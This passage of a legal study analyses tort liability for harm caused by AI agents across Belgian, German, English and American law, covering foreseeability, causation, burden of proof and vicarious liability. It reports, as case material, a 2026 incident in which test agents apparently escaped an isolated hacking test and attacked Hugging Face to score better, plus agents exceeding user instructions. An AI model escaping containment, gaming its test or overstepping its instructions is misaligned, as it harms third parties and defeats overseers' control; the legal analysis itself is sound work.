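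Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues for the second approach in American law. She divides the risks of AI into misuse, malfunction and alignment failures, in which a system pursues goals other than the ones people gave it. She thinks the first two are fairly easy, since people who misuse a system usually mean to do harm, and a malfunction usually causes the sort of damage one would expect from it. Alignment failures are harder because experts constantly warn of them but cannot say which one will happen next. Lior thinks courts should describe these harms in general terms, because companies know about the problem and sell the systems anyway. If courts insisted on a detailed description, companies could use the alignment problem to avoid liability altogether. She sees no need to change the law, because the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law,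 leaves the level of description to "judgment and common sense".

Lior is right that a very specific description would let almost every defendant escape liability, but a very general one would make every harm foreseeable. She cites the thought experiment about an AI system that destroys the world to make paperclips as evidence that people can foresee catastrophic harm. If that is enough, the foreseeability requirement no longer excludes any claim. Such a general description also gives developers no guidance on which precautions to take.

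Yao accepts Lior's approach for establishing a duty of care, but points out that it does not divide fault among several parties. In the case of the agent that committed its user to a sponsorship in Davos, both the user and the developer could foresee that an agent with so much freedom might overstep its instructions. Foreseeability in general terms therefore does not determine which of them should pay, or how much.

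Both Belgian readings can be true of the same system, because a company can be almost sure that its agent will do harm without being able to predict which harm. Suppose that the agent carries out 10,000 tasks a day and that one task in a million ends in a harmful act that nobody asked for. The company should expect about 3.65 such acts a year, and the chance of at least one is about 97%. If there are 1,000 different harmful acts, all equally likely, the chance that any particular one will happen in a given year is less than 0.4%.

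If each harmful act causes an average loss of €20,000, the expected loss is €73,000 a year. A general precaution that prevents half of these acts, such as having a person approve anything irreversible, is worth up to €36,500 a year. A precaution against only one of the 1,000 possible acts is worth at most €73 a year. It would therefore be reasonable to blame the company for having no approval step, but not for failing to guard against the exact act that happened.

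This suggests that courts should describe the harm only as precisely as needed to identify the missing precaution. The Restatement supports this approach by limiting liability to harm resulting from the risks that made the conduct careless. The standard example is an adult who hands a loaded gun to a child, which is careless because the child might shoot someone. If the child instead drops the gun and breaks somebody's toe, the adult is not liable, because the risk of dropping the gun is not what made handing it over careless. Similarly, a company that lets its agent make payments without approval should be liable for any unauthorised payment, however odd the reason for it. But the missing approval step would not make the company liable if the agent published a defamatory article.

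Abungu favours claimants for a different reason. Developers choose to build systems that perform well over ones that people can easily interpret, and to let agents work out the steps for themselves. In his view, developers should not be able to rely on unpredictability they created. He wants American judges to accept, at the duty stage, that a developer can foresee any personal injury resulting from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of its agents. Juries would still decide whether the developer was careful and whether the harm was too remote.

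The weak part of this argument is that no developer could build a general-purpose agent from the more transparent alternatives Abungu lists: decision trees, rule-based software and small neural networks. A developer that chose a large neural network was choosing to make a useful product, which is not careless in itself. So the argument comes close to supporting liability without fault. It is more convincing for smaller decisions, such as letting an agent send money without confirmation, because the developer could have decided differently and still had an agent to sell. Abungu also restricts the proposal to personal injury, so it would not help Hugging Face.

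According to Yao, California's AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence simply that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still present evidence that the harm was unforeseeable, so the statute does not settle how precisely a court should describe the harm when deciding whether it was foreseeable.

### Force majeure

Belgian law also lets defendants raise foreseeability as an excuse. Under Article 6.7 of the new code, force majeure excuses a person who could not possibly have complied with the rule of conduct, unless the impossibility was their own fault. The judge considers whether the event was unforeseeable or unavoidable, but neither is a strict requirement. The excuse matters most when the defendant broke a specific legal rule, because in Belgium that is a fault even if the harm was unforeseeable.

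Suppose a self-driving car suddenly drives through a red light and hits a cyclist while someone is supervising it. The supervising driver has broken the traffic rules, but could argue that the car's manoeuvre was as unexpected as a heart attack at the wheel, since its makers had programmed it to obey those rules. Belgian scholars think courts might accept this argument. It should succeed if the car gave no warning and left no time to brake, but not if the driver was looking at a phone or had seen the car ignore red lights before, because the failure to intervene would then be the driver's own fault.

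The provider of an AI system could also argue that nobody could have foreseen an opaque system's error. The argument seems much weaker here, because claimants will usually complain that the provider did too little testing or monitoring, and an unpredictable system can still be tested. If anything, its unpredictability is a reason to do more of both. A provider that knew its system was unpredictable would also find it hard to show that the situation was not its own fault. Force majeure is therefore likely to help users of AI systems more than the companies that make them, provided that judges consider exactly what was impossible.

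### Foreseeing the July 2026 incident

Both sides in a case about the July 2026 incident could find support in what OpenAI and Hugging Face have published. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". Hugging Face's chief executive called it "possibly the first of its kind" (Fortune, 2026). The agents also used previously unknown flaws. If a court had to decide whether OpenAI could have foreseen this particular attack by this particular route, the answer would be no.

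On the other hand, OpenAI said in its first statement that the test ran in a "highly isolated environment". That isolation is evidence that OpenAI took care, but also that it saw a danger in letting these models reach the outside world. The result depends on how the court describes the harm:

| Description of the harm | What people knew before 9 July 2026 | Foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent does some kind of damage | Researchers had warned of this for years | Yes, but too vague to identify a precaution |
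| Agents in a hacking test reach the internet without permission | OpenAI had isolated the test, and its staff had seen agents get out | Yes |
| Agents that get out break into another company's systems | The models were attempting attacks, and models were known to cheat on tests | Probably |
| Agents attack Hugging Face through these particular flaws | Nobody knew of the flaws | No |

The second and third descriptions are the useful ones because better isolation or stopping the test would have dealt with both. The public already knew a good deal about the underlying behaviour. OpenAI itself says that reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in an unintended way, has long been known. It cites a boat-racing game from about ten years ago in which an agent kept collecting the same targets and never finished the course. In spring 2026, *The AI Criminal Mastermind* warned that an agent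 with a lawful task might go beyond its instructions and commit a crime, and gave a cyberattack on a rival business as an example of what agents could soon plan.

OpenAI also had information that the public did not, including what its staff had seen in May. In early July, heavy agent activity caused an outage in an internal service. Staff repaired the service and restarted the cybersecurity tests, and within days the agents were attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage did not know how significant the earlier signs were, but this would be a poor defence under the Belgian criterion of good organisation.

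On 29 September, a public interest law group sued OpenAI in a California state court, alleging that the company knew hundreds of rogue agents were running amok without proper safeguards (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). In November, California's attorney general also sued, alleging that OpenAI made agents without adequate safeguards and monitoring (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). OpenAI replied that this suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

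If the law group can prove its allegation, foreseeability will be mostly settled, because the court will not have to guess what a reasonable company would have expected. But exactly what OpenAI knew would still matter. Its published account shows that some staff knew agents had reached the internet, which is less than knowing they would attack other companies.

The other victims could face a problem like Helen Palsgraf's. The agents also got into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. A court that followed Cardozo would ask whether a reasonable company could have foreseen danger to that customer. OpenAI could argue that it had no reason to think of Modal's customers. The customer could answer that an agent with internet access can reach almost anyone online, so danger to any of them was foreseeable. The customer's argument seems stronger for agents whose task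 is to break into computers, although accepting it would extend the duty to an enormous number of people.

### The first victims

A defendant's ignorance of a danger is most likely to be excusable the first time that danger causes harm. In the English case *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two men had been paralysed in 1947 after a hospital gave them a spinal anaesthetic. The hospital had kept the glass ampoules in disinfectant, which had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. The medical profession learned of this danger only in 1951. The Court of Appeal rejected the men's claims, and Lord Justice Denning said that "we must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles". He added that a hospital that did the same thing after the danger became known would be negligent.

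AI incidents should have the same effect. In the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, Axios reports. An AI company whose test agents attack someone in December 2026 can no longer call the attack unprecedented, even if it has not followed the news about its competitors.

The number of first victims depends on how broadly courts define the harm. If every new method of attack counts as a new kind of harm, each one will have a first victim who may get nothing, and agents are good at finding new methods. If courts treat all these methods as one kind of harm, in which agents escape from tests and attack outsiders, only the earliest victims face this risk. Hugging Face may be one of them, but it has an advantage the patients in *Roe* lacked, because OpenAI's own staff had seen warning signs.

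A plaintiff has that advantage only if it knows about the signs. A company's unpublished incidents and near misses count as things it knew. Hugging Face can point to what OpenAI's staff saw in May because OpenAI published it. The first victim of a more secretive company would have to find records of such incidents during the lawsuit or rely on what the public knew.

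## Proving cause when the system is opaque

A claimant who has shown that an AI company was careless must also show that the carelessness caused the harm. Under the but-for test, the judge asks whether the harm would still have happened if the company had acted as a careful person would have and everything else had stayed the same.

The English case *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969) shows how a claim can fail for lack of causation. Three night watchmen came to a hospital vomiting after drinking tea, and the doctor on duty had a nurse send them home. One of them died a few hours later of arsenic poisoning. The doctor had been careless, but the man's widow received nothing because he would have died even if the doctor had seen him at once, since nobody could have given him the antidote in time.

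Belgian lawyers use the term "lawful alternative" for the careful conduct imagined in place of what the defendant did. Under Article 6.18 of the new Belgian code, as translated in *Book 6*, an act is a cause if the damage "would not have occurred as it did" without that act.

### The chatbot that invents a crime

Belgian scholars have applied this test to a chatbot that falsely tells a user that they killed their partner. Suppose the story damages the user's reputation. The damage would not have happened without the chatbot's statement, but the statement is not itself anybody's fault. The claimant has to identify something that a person or company did carelessly, such as releasing the chatbot after too little testing, and the judge then has to imagine a release after proper testing. Language models sometimes invent facts even when their developers are careful, so the properly tested chatbot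 might have told the same story, in which case the poor testing did not cause the harm.

The severity of this problem depends on which precaution was missing. If the developer carelessly left out a filter that checks the chatbot's answers, nobody needs to know why the model produced the accusation, because an expert can run that filter on the saved answer and see whether the answer is blocked. The same goes for a missing approval step, because a judge can usually tell whether a person reading the answer would have stopped it.

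Careless training or testing is much harder, since better training would have produced a different model. But an expert can do something that was impossible in *Barnett*, which is to repeat the event. Suppose the expert gives the original model the same conversation 1,000 times and it makes a false accusation 50 times. A properly trained version does so 20 times. Of every 50 accusations by the original model, about 20 would have happened anyway and 30 would not. The probability that careless training caused this particular accusation is therefore:

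(50 − 20) / 50 = 60%

If the careful version had made 30 false accusations, the probability would be only 40%. It passes 50% when the careless version fails more than twice as often as the careful one.

The calculation assumes that better training never causes an accusation that the original model would not have made. It also requires a carefully trained version of the model for comparison, and perhaps nobody built one. The expert could use a later model from the same developer, but that model will differ in other ways. If the chatbot relied on stored memories of earlier conversations, the expert needs those as well.

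The phrase "as it did" in the Belgian article is also hard to apply to AI output. Almost any change in training would alter the exact words of an answer, so if the phrase required identical wording, almost any careless training decision would count as a cause of every harmful sentence. It would be more sensible for a court to ask whether a similarly serious false accusation would still have reached the same people.

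In the July 2026 incident too, cause is easier to prove for a missing safeguard than for careless training. Hugging Face could hardly show that better-trained models would have stayed out of its servers. But regardless of why the agents attacked, the attack would almost certainly not have happened if OpenAI had stopped the tests after the June alert and resumed them only once the agents could not reach the internet.

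The but-for test also gives an absurd result when two causes are each enough on their own. Suppose two companies carelessly let their agents flood a small web shop with requests at the same moment, and either flood would have taken the shop offline. Each company could say that the shop would have gone down even without its agents, and both would escape liability. Article 6.18 avoids this result by treating both floods as causes. De Rey traces the correction to the American Restatement. American courts had met the problem in cases where separate fires merged.

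### How sure the court must be

A 60% probability that carelessness caused a loss is enough to prove causation in some countries but not in others. In England and the United States, the claimant in an ordinary civil case has to show that a disputed fact is more likely than not. A claimant who shows a 60% probability therefore recovers the whole loss, while one who shows only 50% recovers nothing.

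German judges must be convinced that a fact is true. The Federal Court of Justice held in 1970, in the case of a woman who said she was Anastasia, the last Tsar's youngest daughter, that this requires a degree of certainty that silences doubt without completely excluding it. Lawyers usually call this near-certainty, and a 60% probability falls well short of it.

German law lowers the standard of proof for part of the claim. The claimant has to meet the full standard in proving that the careless act caused the injury to a protected interest, such as the destruction of a machine. For the losses that follow from the injury, such as the profits the machine would have earned, § 287 of the Code of Civil Procedure lets the judge accept a considerably lower probability. This does not help the user of the chatbot much, because the doubt is about whether the careless act caused the injury.

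Belgium comes between the two. According to Joisten (2023), in *Nouveau livre 6 du Code civil*, the claimant must normally prove causation with a reasonable degree of certainty, but in certain cases has to show only that it is plausible. The plausibility rule covers facts that by their nature nobody could reasonably be expected to prove with certainty. The notes to the Belgian rules of evidence mention a probability of 75%, which is higher than the word "plausible" suggests. Belgium's highest court applied the rule to causation in 2022, in a case about a child born prematurely and disabled after a road accident. The rule seems a natural fit for harm involving an opaque AI system, though a defendant could argue that causation is difficult to prove only because the proof is expensive.

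Judges rarely put a number on how convinced they are, so the countries may differ less in practice than these descriptions suggest. The difference should matter most when experts can calculate a probability by repeating the event, as they often can with AI systems. An expert report that puts the probability at 60% is unlikely to convince a German judge.

### Who holds the evidence

For all these calculations, the expert needs the right version of the model, its settings, the instructions the deployer gave it and the records of what it did. The defendant usually has all of them. Lack of access to this evidence is often a bigger obstacle to proving cause than the system's opacity, because a judge does not have to know why a model produced an answer, only whether careful conduct would have led to a different result.

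A claimant in an American federal court can demand any relevant material that is not legally privileged, if the request is proportionate to the case. The claimant can also question the defendant's employees under oath before trial. In an AI case, this could bring out test results, internal warnings, staff messages and logs, and the claimant might also get supervised access to the model itself. Companies can ask the judge to protect trade secrets, but the judge normally does this by restricting who sees the material, and the claimant's experts can still use it.

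In the American system, the claimant has to describe a plausible claim before getting any of this, which is difficult when the company holds all the facts. Searching millions of log entries is also expensive. If electronic records are lost because a company failed to take reasonable steps to keep them, and they can't be replaced, the judge may tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable to the company, but only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. A company that routinely deletes its agents' logs after 30 days, before it has reason to expect a lawsuit, therefore risks very little.

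English courts also require the parties to disclose documents, including ones that harm their own case. Claimants on the continent get much less:

- In Germany, a judge may order a party to produce a document that one of the parties has referred to, but the claimant has to identify it fairly precisely. A claimant who has never seen a developer's files does not know what to name. Judges do sometimes expect a defendant who alone knows the facts to give its own detailed account, and treat the claimant's version as admitted if it does not.
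- In France, Article 145 of the Code of Civil Procedure lets a judge order measures to secure evidence before any lawsuit, if there is a legitimate reason. A court could use this to have an expert copy an agent's logs before the deployer deletes them.
- In Belgium, a judge may order a party to hand over a document if there are strong signs that the party has it and that it proves a relevant fact.

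These powers are useful for finding a known log file but would rarely uncover an internal warning that the claimant has never heard of.

### Inferring what happened from the event itself

Sometimes an accident is good evidence of its own cause. In the English case *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse in Liverpool onto a man in the street. He could not say what anyone inside had done wrong. The court held that a barrel does not fall out of a warehouse without some carelessness and left it to the owner to prove otherwise. Common-law lawyers call this rule *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". It applies only when the accident is of a kind that does not normally happen unless someone is careless, and the defendant controlled whatever caused it.

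False statements by chatbots do not meet the first condition, because they happen even when everyone has been careful. A wrong diagnosis by a medical AI system is similar, since good doctors make mistakes too. The inference is stronger when a safeguard has failed. Suppose a company limits its agent to payments of €500 and the agent sends €50,000 to a stranger. A working limit would have stopped the payment, so somebody probably set the limit up badly or never tested it. But if one company built the agent, another supplied the payment tool and a third chose the settings, the claimant may be unable to say which of them controlled the limit.

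German courts use prima facie evidence (*Anscheinsbeweis*) in much the same way. If experience shows that events of a certain type usually have a certain cause, the judge may accept that cause without detailed proof. The standard example is a rear-end collision, where the judge assumes that the rear driver was following too closely or not paying attention. The defendant can rebut this assumption without disproving it, by proving facts that make a different explanation a serious possibility, for instance that the car in front had just swerved into the lane.

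This device depends on experience of what usually happens, which a new AI system lacks. However, thousands of customers may use the same version of a model, so experience can build up in weeks. If logs showed that one version nearly always deleted files after a particular error message, a court could treat that as the typical course of events in the next case. The claimant would again need the logs, or reports from enough other users.

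### Moving the burden to the defendant

The German fowl pest case of 1968 went further. A vet had vaccinated a farm's chickens against fowl pest, and a few days later the disease broke out and killed more than 4,000 of them. The vaccine contained live virus, probably because of contamination at the factory. The farmer could not show which employee had made a mistake or what the producer should have done differently. The Federal Court of Justice held that, once the farmer had proved that a defective product had caused the damage, the producer had to prove that it had not been at fault. The producer knew how it organised and checked its production, but the farmer had no way to find out.

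The reasoning fits AI developers well, since they know how they trained and tested a model and their victims do not. But the case helps victims more with proving fault than with proving cause. The farmer still had to prove that the vaccine was defective when it left the factory and that the vaccine, not an infection from a neighbouring farm, had killed his chickens. Strict product liability now achieves much of the same result, and the new Product Liability Directive adds presumptions about defects and cause.

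Two other German rules do affect the proof of cause. In 1988 the Federal Court of Justice ruled on a returnable lemonade bottle that had exploded and injured a child. Normally the child would have had to prove that the bottle was already damaged when it left the bottling plant. The court held that this burden could pass to the bottler if the bottler had failed in its duty to inspect its used bottles and reliably record their condition. Medical law has a comparable rule, now in § 630h BGB. If a doctor makes a gross error that could generally cause the injury the patient suffered, the law presumes that it did.

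The bottle case would be a good model for AI agents. Keeping logs is cheap, and without them a claimant often cannot show what an agent did or which instruction led to it. If a court held that a careful deployer must keep logs, it could require a deployer without logs to prove that its carelessness did not cause the harm. The rule would also remove the advantage of deleting records early. But German courts developed it for products whose physical condition a producer could check before sale, and they might not extend it to software that somebody else runs.

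Belgian judges have a more general power to shift the burden of proof. Article 8.4 of the Civil Code allows this in exceptional circumstances, when the normal rule would be manifestly unreasonable. The judge must first have ordered every useful investigation and made sure that the parties cooperated. A judge could use this power against a provider whose system remains unexplained after an expert has examined it.

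The British Columbia Law Institute's *Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2024) recommends keeping liability based on fault but making proof easier for claimants in appropriate cases. Its recommendations are designed so that either a legislature or a court could adopt them. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have brought presumptions that ease proof into the law of every EU country.

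### Several possible culprits

A claimant may be able to prove that one of several careless people caused the harm without being able to say which. In the California case *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. There was a 50% chance that each man had fired it, so on ordinary principles the injured hunter would have lost against both. The court made each man prove that the pellet was not his, and since neither could, both were liable.

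The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, faced a larger version of this problem in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Several employers in turn had carelessly exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. Medical experts could not establish which exposure had started the disease. The court held that, to prove causation, a worker needed to show only that an employer's carelessness had materially increased the risk. In *Barker v Corus* (2006) it limited each employer's payment to its share of the risk. Parliament reversed that decision for mesothelioma within months, so a victim could again recover full damages from any one of the employers.

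English courts apply this exception narrowly. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a hospital had carelessly given a premature baby too much oxygen, and the baby was left almost blind. Excess oxygen was one of five possible causes, and the other four were unrelated to the mistake. The House of Lords refused to accept the increased risk as proof and ordered a new trial. A harmful act by an AI agent will often look more like *Wilsher*, because a flaw in training, a misleading document or an ambiguous instruction could each have led to it.

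*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage and that caused cancer in some of their daughters many years later. By then Judith Sindell could not find out which of about 200 manufacturers had made the pills her mother took. The Supreme Court of California allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a part of her loss equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made those pills.

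This solution worked because every company's pills were the same, so market share was a fair measure of the chance that a company had caused the harm. Models from different AI developers behave differently, and a developer with 30% of the market may be responsible for far fewer than 30% of accidents of a certain kind. But the method could work for an open-weight model, which its developer publishes so that anyone can run it. If ten hosting companies run identical copies without the usual safeguards, and one copy carries out a fraud that nobody can trace to a particular company, each company's share of total use would be a reasonable substitute for market share.

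### Paying in proportion to probability

Most of these devices keep the all-or-nothing rule and change only who wins. Belgium has now adopted proportional liability, under which a defendant pays a share of the loss equal to the probability that it was the cause. Joisten points out that a victim who cannot prove causation normally receives nothing, but that two articles of Book 6 make exceptions.

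Article 6.22 applies when the damage might have happened even if the defendant had acted lawfully, so it is uncertain whether the defendant's fault was a necessary condition. For example, a chatbot might have made a false accusation even if it had been trained carefully. If there is a 60% probability that careless training caused the accusation and the loss is €50,000, the user receives €30,000.

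In another example, from Belgian scholars, a hospital uses an AI system to decide which patients need emergency treatment first. The system keeps learning from new data, picks up a distorted pattern, and moves a critically ill patient down the list. Nobody can tell whether better monitoring by the hospital would have prevented this. If the court finds that the hospital should have monitored the system and that monitoring would have had a 30% chance of catching the error, the patient can recover 30% of the loss. An English patient would probably receive nothing. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a hospital's late diagnosis cost a boy a 25% chance of avoiding a permanent hip disability, and the House of Lords rejected his claim because he would probably have been disabled anyway.

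Belgian courts had reached similar results before the reform by treating a lost chance as a separate kind of damage. The legislator thought that the new approach "does not alter the ultimate outcome", but De Rey notes that Dutch scholars disagree about whether the two methods are interchangeable. The article also has limits:

- The probability can be small, but it must be real and not merely hypothetical.
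- If the judge is reasonably certain that the fault caused the damage, the victim recovers everything.
- The article covers faults, including those of people for whom the defendant is responsible. It does not cover strict liability for defective objects, animals or products. Joisten reports criticism of this restriction as a possible breach of constitutional equality, since victims could previously claim a lost chance in some of these cases.

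The case for proportional liability is stronger when one system does the same task many times. Suppose 100 people each lose €10,000 through a type of error that a careless developer made more common, and 40 of the errors would not have happened with proper care. No victim can show which group they belong to. Under the English rule, each has only a 40% chance of having been harmed by the carelessness, so every claim fails and the developer pays nothing for the €400,000 of harm it caused. Under Article 6.22, each receives €4,000, and the developer pays exactly €400,000. If it had caused 60 of the errors, the English rule would make it pay for all 100.

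The objection is that no individual gets the right amount. Forty people receive €4,000 for a loss that the developer caused in full, and 60 receive €4,000 for a loss that it did not cause. According to the explanatory notes published by the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, the victim bears the weight of chance under fault liability, a principle these payments do not fit easily. They still seem better than never holding the developer liable, particularly as a developer could then predict that nobody would be able to prove anything.

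Article 6.23 deals with uncertainty about who caused the harm. Suppose an agent run by a logistics company deletes a customer's database, causing a €1 million loss. An investigation finds three careless acts: the developer trained the model badly, a supplier delivered a faulty tool, and the logistics company gave confusing instructions. Any of them could have caused the deletion. It is clear from the evidence that only one did, but not which one. The probability of having caused it is 45% for the developer, 35% for the supplier and 20% for the logistics company.

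Under all-or-nothing proof, the customer receives nothing because no party's probability of having caused the loss reaches 50%, even though one of the three careless parties certainly caused it. Under Article 6.23, each party pays in proportion to the probability that it caused the loss. Some legal systems instead make each party liable for the whole amount, as § 830 BGB does when it is certain that one of several wrongdoers caused the damage. De Rey notes that two sets of European model rules drafted by academics disagree, one favouring shares and the other full liability.

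| Rule | Developer (45%) | Tool supplier (35%) | Logistics company (20%) | Customer receives | Customer receives if the supplier is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Shares (Article 6.23) | €450,000 | €350,000 | €200,000 | €1,000,000 | €650,000 |
| Each liable for everything | up to €1,000,000 | up to €1,000,000 | up to €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 |

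The Belgian legislator chose to divide liability into shares because full liability could ruin a party that had contributed very little to the risk. As a result, the customer has to find and sue all three and bears the loss if one of them cannot pay.

A party that proves it was not the cause pays nothing. If the tool supplier proved this and the evidence about the other two stayed the same, the developer's probability would rise to 45/65, or about 69%, and the logistics company's to about 31%. They would owe roughly €692,000 and €308,000. An English court would order the developer to pay the full million, so the customer there gains a great deal when one party proves it was not the cause.

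### Are the acts similar enough?

Article 6.23 applies only if the parties' acts are "similar". The acts in the example are training a model, supplying a tool and writing instructions, and they probably do not qualify. Belgian commentators have in mind cases like DES, in which every company made the same drug, or asbestos, in which successive employers exposed a worker to the same dust. One argues that making a product is not similar to selling it, so the article could not cover a whole distribution chain.

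Other Belgian scholars have nevertheless applied it to a self-driving car that fails to recognise a pedestrian. They would divide liability among the developer of the algorithm, the supplier of the sensors, the car manufacturer, the company that trained the system and perhaps an owner who had not installed an update. They do not explain why these acts are similar.

The drafting history partly supports both sides. According to Joisten, the bill originally required acts "of the same nature", and the Council of State, which advises on Belgian legislation, suggested deleting those words. Parliament replaced them with "similar", which suggests that it wanted a looser condition, but it did not remove the condition altogether.

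The narrower reading seems more likely to prevail. A judge can use market share and length of exposure to compare parties that did the same thing. No common measure exists for a badly trained model and a confusing instruction, and experts would have to test each fault separately to produce the figures of 45%, 35% and 20%. A court could more easily apply the article to several companies that ran the same model without safeguards, or to two developers whose agents were doing the same task when one of the agents deleted the file.

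If the acts are not similar, the customer could try Article 6.22 against each party. Its wording seems to fit, because the database might have been lost even if the developer had trained its model properly. The amounts would again be €450,000, €350,000 and €200,000. Belgian scholars disagree about whether this is allowed, and some would apply the article only to doubt about what careful conduct would have changed, not to doubt about what actually happened. On that view, the customer might receive nothing.

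The customer would therefore do better to look for a fault that mattered whichever of the three explanations is true. If the logistics company should have required a person to approve deletions, its failure to do so would be a cause in the ordinary sense, because approval would probably have saved the database whether the model, the tool or the instructions were to blame. The company would then owe the full €1 million.

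## Who answers for what an AI agent does

The logistics company can owe the customer €1 million because it is a legal person. It owns property, a claimant can sue it, and a court can order it to pay. The agent that deleted the database is not a legal person, so the customer cannot win by proving only that the agent did it. Every tort claim over an AI agent has to show that a human being or a company is liable.

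The software maintainer whom an agent attacked in a blog post could consider holding four parties responsible: the developer, who trained the model; the deployer, who set the agent up and allowed it to publish; the user, who gave the agent the task of working on the maintainer's project; and the agent itself. One operator seems to have been both deployer and user in that case, but a travel company that offers its customers a booking agent is a deployer with thousands of users.

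### Each person's own mistakes

A claimant would ordinarily have to show that the developer, deployer or user was careless, and what a court can blame each of them for depends on what they controlled. A developer decides how to train and test a model and what it should refuse to do. A deployer decides which accounts the agent can open, who watches it and which actions need approval. A user often controls only the instructions. Someone who asks a booking agent for a cheap flight has not been careless if the agent overloads an airline's website while searching. It would be different if the agent had asked to send 50,000 requests and the user had clicked yes.

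The roles of developer and deployer can shift. A deployer that retrains a model on its own data, or removes its filters, takes over decisions that the developer had made and should answer for them. A developer can watch for trouble and cut off a customer while it runs the model on its own servers, but not after it publishes the model for anyone to download.

A company is also normally liable for harm caused by its employees' carelessness at work, such as an engineer leaving a test environment open. This rule alone will cover many AI cases.

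Negligence law does not cover harm caused by an AI agent when everyone involved was careful. If a clerk at an accounting firm carelessly deletes a client's files, the firm has to pay for the loss, even if it hired, trained and supervised the clerk perfectly. If the firm replaces the clerk with an agent that makes the same mistake, a client without a claim in contract has to prove that the firm or the developer was at fault, and may get nothing. It is hard to see why the client should be worse off because the firm saved money by using an agent.

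### Treating the agent like an employee

Many lawyers would close this gap by treating the agent like an employee. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The usual justifications are that the employer profits from the work, controls how the employee does it and can insure against mistakes.

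An employer is usually still liable when an employee disobeys orders. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Co* (1862), a bus driver blocked a rival's bus against his company's written orders, and the company still had to pay. In the American case *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a sailor came back drunk to his Coast Guard ship and, for no apparent reason, opened the valves of the floating dry dock it was in. The court held the government liable because damage by returning sailors is a risk of running a ship. But in 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable when an auditor published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta.

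An AI agent has no private life in which to pursue a personal grudge, so this condition is easier to meet than with people. OpenAI could argue that it told its models to hack only inside the test environment, but *Limpus* suggests this would not help much. The agents attacked Hugging Face to do better on a test OpenAI had set them, which looks like a misguided attempt to do their job.

The analogy with employers fails at an earlier step. An employer is liable for a wrong that the employee committed, which in English and American law generally means that the employee was legally at fault. An AI agent owes nobody a duty and cannot be at fault, so a court would have to ask whether the act would have been careless if a person had done it. That question is easy to answer when an agent deletes files, but much harder when it reads 10,000 pages in a minute and misses one line.

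The experts who advised the European Commission in 2019 thought that a business using autonomous technology in place of human helpers should be liable for it in the same way as it would be for those helpers. Courts would measure the technology against a human at first, and against comparable technology once it outperforms people. The standard would then rise over time, as under Diamantis's proposal.

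Under § 831 of the German Civil Code (BGB), an employer is liable if its helper unlawfully causes harm, even if the helper was not at fault. This suits AI better than the English rule, but the employer is not liable if it proves that it chose and supervised the helper with proper care, or that the harm would have happened anyway. Applied to an agent, § 831 would make the deployer prove that it had picked a suitable model and supervised it. This would help a client who cannot see how the firm works internally, but the careful accounting firm would still not have to pay.

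It is also unclear who the employer is. The deployer gives the agent its work, but the developer trained it and may change it with an update. In the English case *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), a worker whom one contractor had lent to another broke a sprinkler pipe and flooded a factory. Both contractors had been entitled to control his work, so the Court of Appeal held both liable and split the cost equally. A court could treat the developer and deployer the same way if each could have stopped the agent.

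But a court could also decide that the agent is a service that the deployer buys from the developer. People who hire an independent contractor are generally not liable for the contractor's mistakes. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that Barclays Bank was not liable for a self-employed doctor who had allegedly assaulted job applicants during medical examinations that the bank arranged. On this view, the developer, rather than the deployer, would be liable for the agent's mistakes. The analogy can therefore lead to opposite results, depending on which kind of worker the court compares the agent to.

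The analogy seems most convincing for a business that uses agents to do work its staff used to do. It would be harsh on a private person who pays a small monthly fee for an assistant, can't inspect it and has no business insurance. Legislatures or courts that adopt the analogy should probably limit it to businesses.

### Making the agent itself liable

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the legal status of "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea the next year. The Commission's expert group found the status unnecessary in 2019, Parliament agreed in 2020 that AI systems did not need legal personality, and the Commission never proposed it.

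A company has no mind and is still a legal person, so a machine's lack of a mind is not enough reason to deny it legal personhood. The practical objections are stronger. Winning against an electronic person is useless unless it has money, so the law would have to require somebody to fund it. If a company runs 100 agents, each with a fund of €50,000, and one agent causes a loss of €2 million, the victim gets €50,000, or 2.5%, and cannot reach the other 99 funds. The expert group warned that this amounts to a cap on liability, and that victims would then try to hold the people behind the electronic person liable, as they already do with companies that have no assets. Requiring the deployer to insure would protect victims better without creating a new kind of legal person.

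It would also be difficult to say who the person is. Developers can run many copies of one model, as OpenAI did in its hacking tests, and a copy may exist for only a few minutes. Fines and damages awards give a company's managers a reason to be more careful, but it is not clear that they would have that effect on software.

The best argument for legal personality concerns an agent that controls money and has no owner anyone can find. But American admiralty law already offers another solution, because it lets a claimant sue a ship itself and have it sold to pay the debt. A legislature could allow similar claims against an ownerless agent's money without making the agent a legal person.

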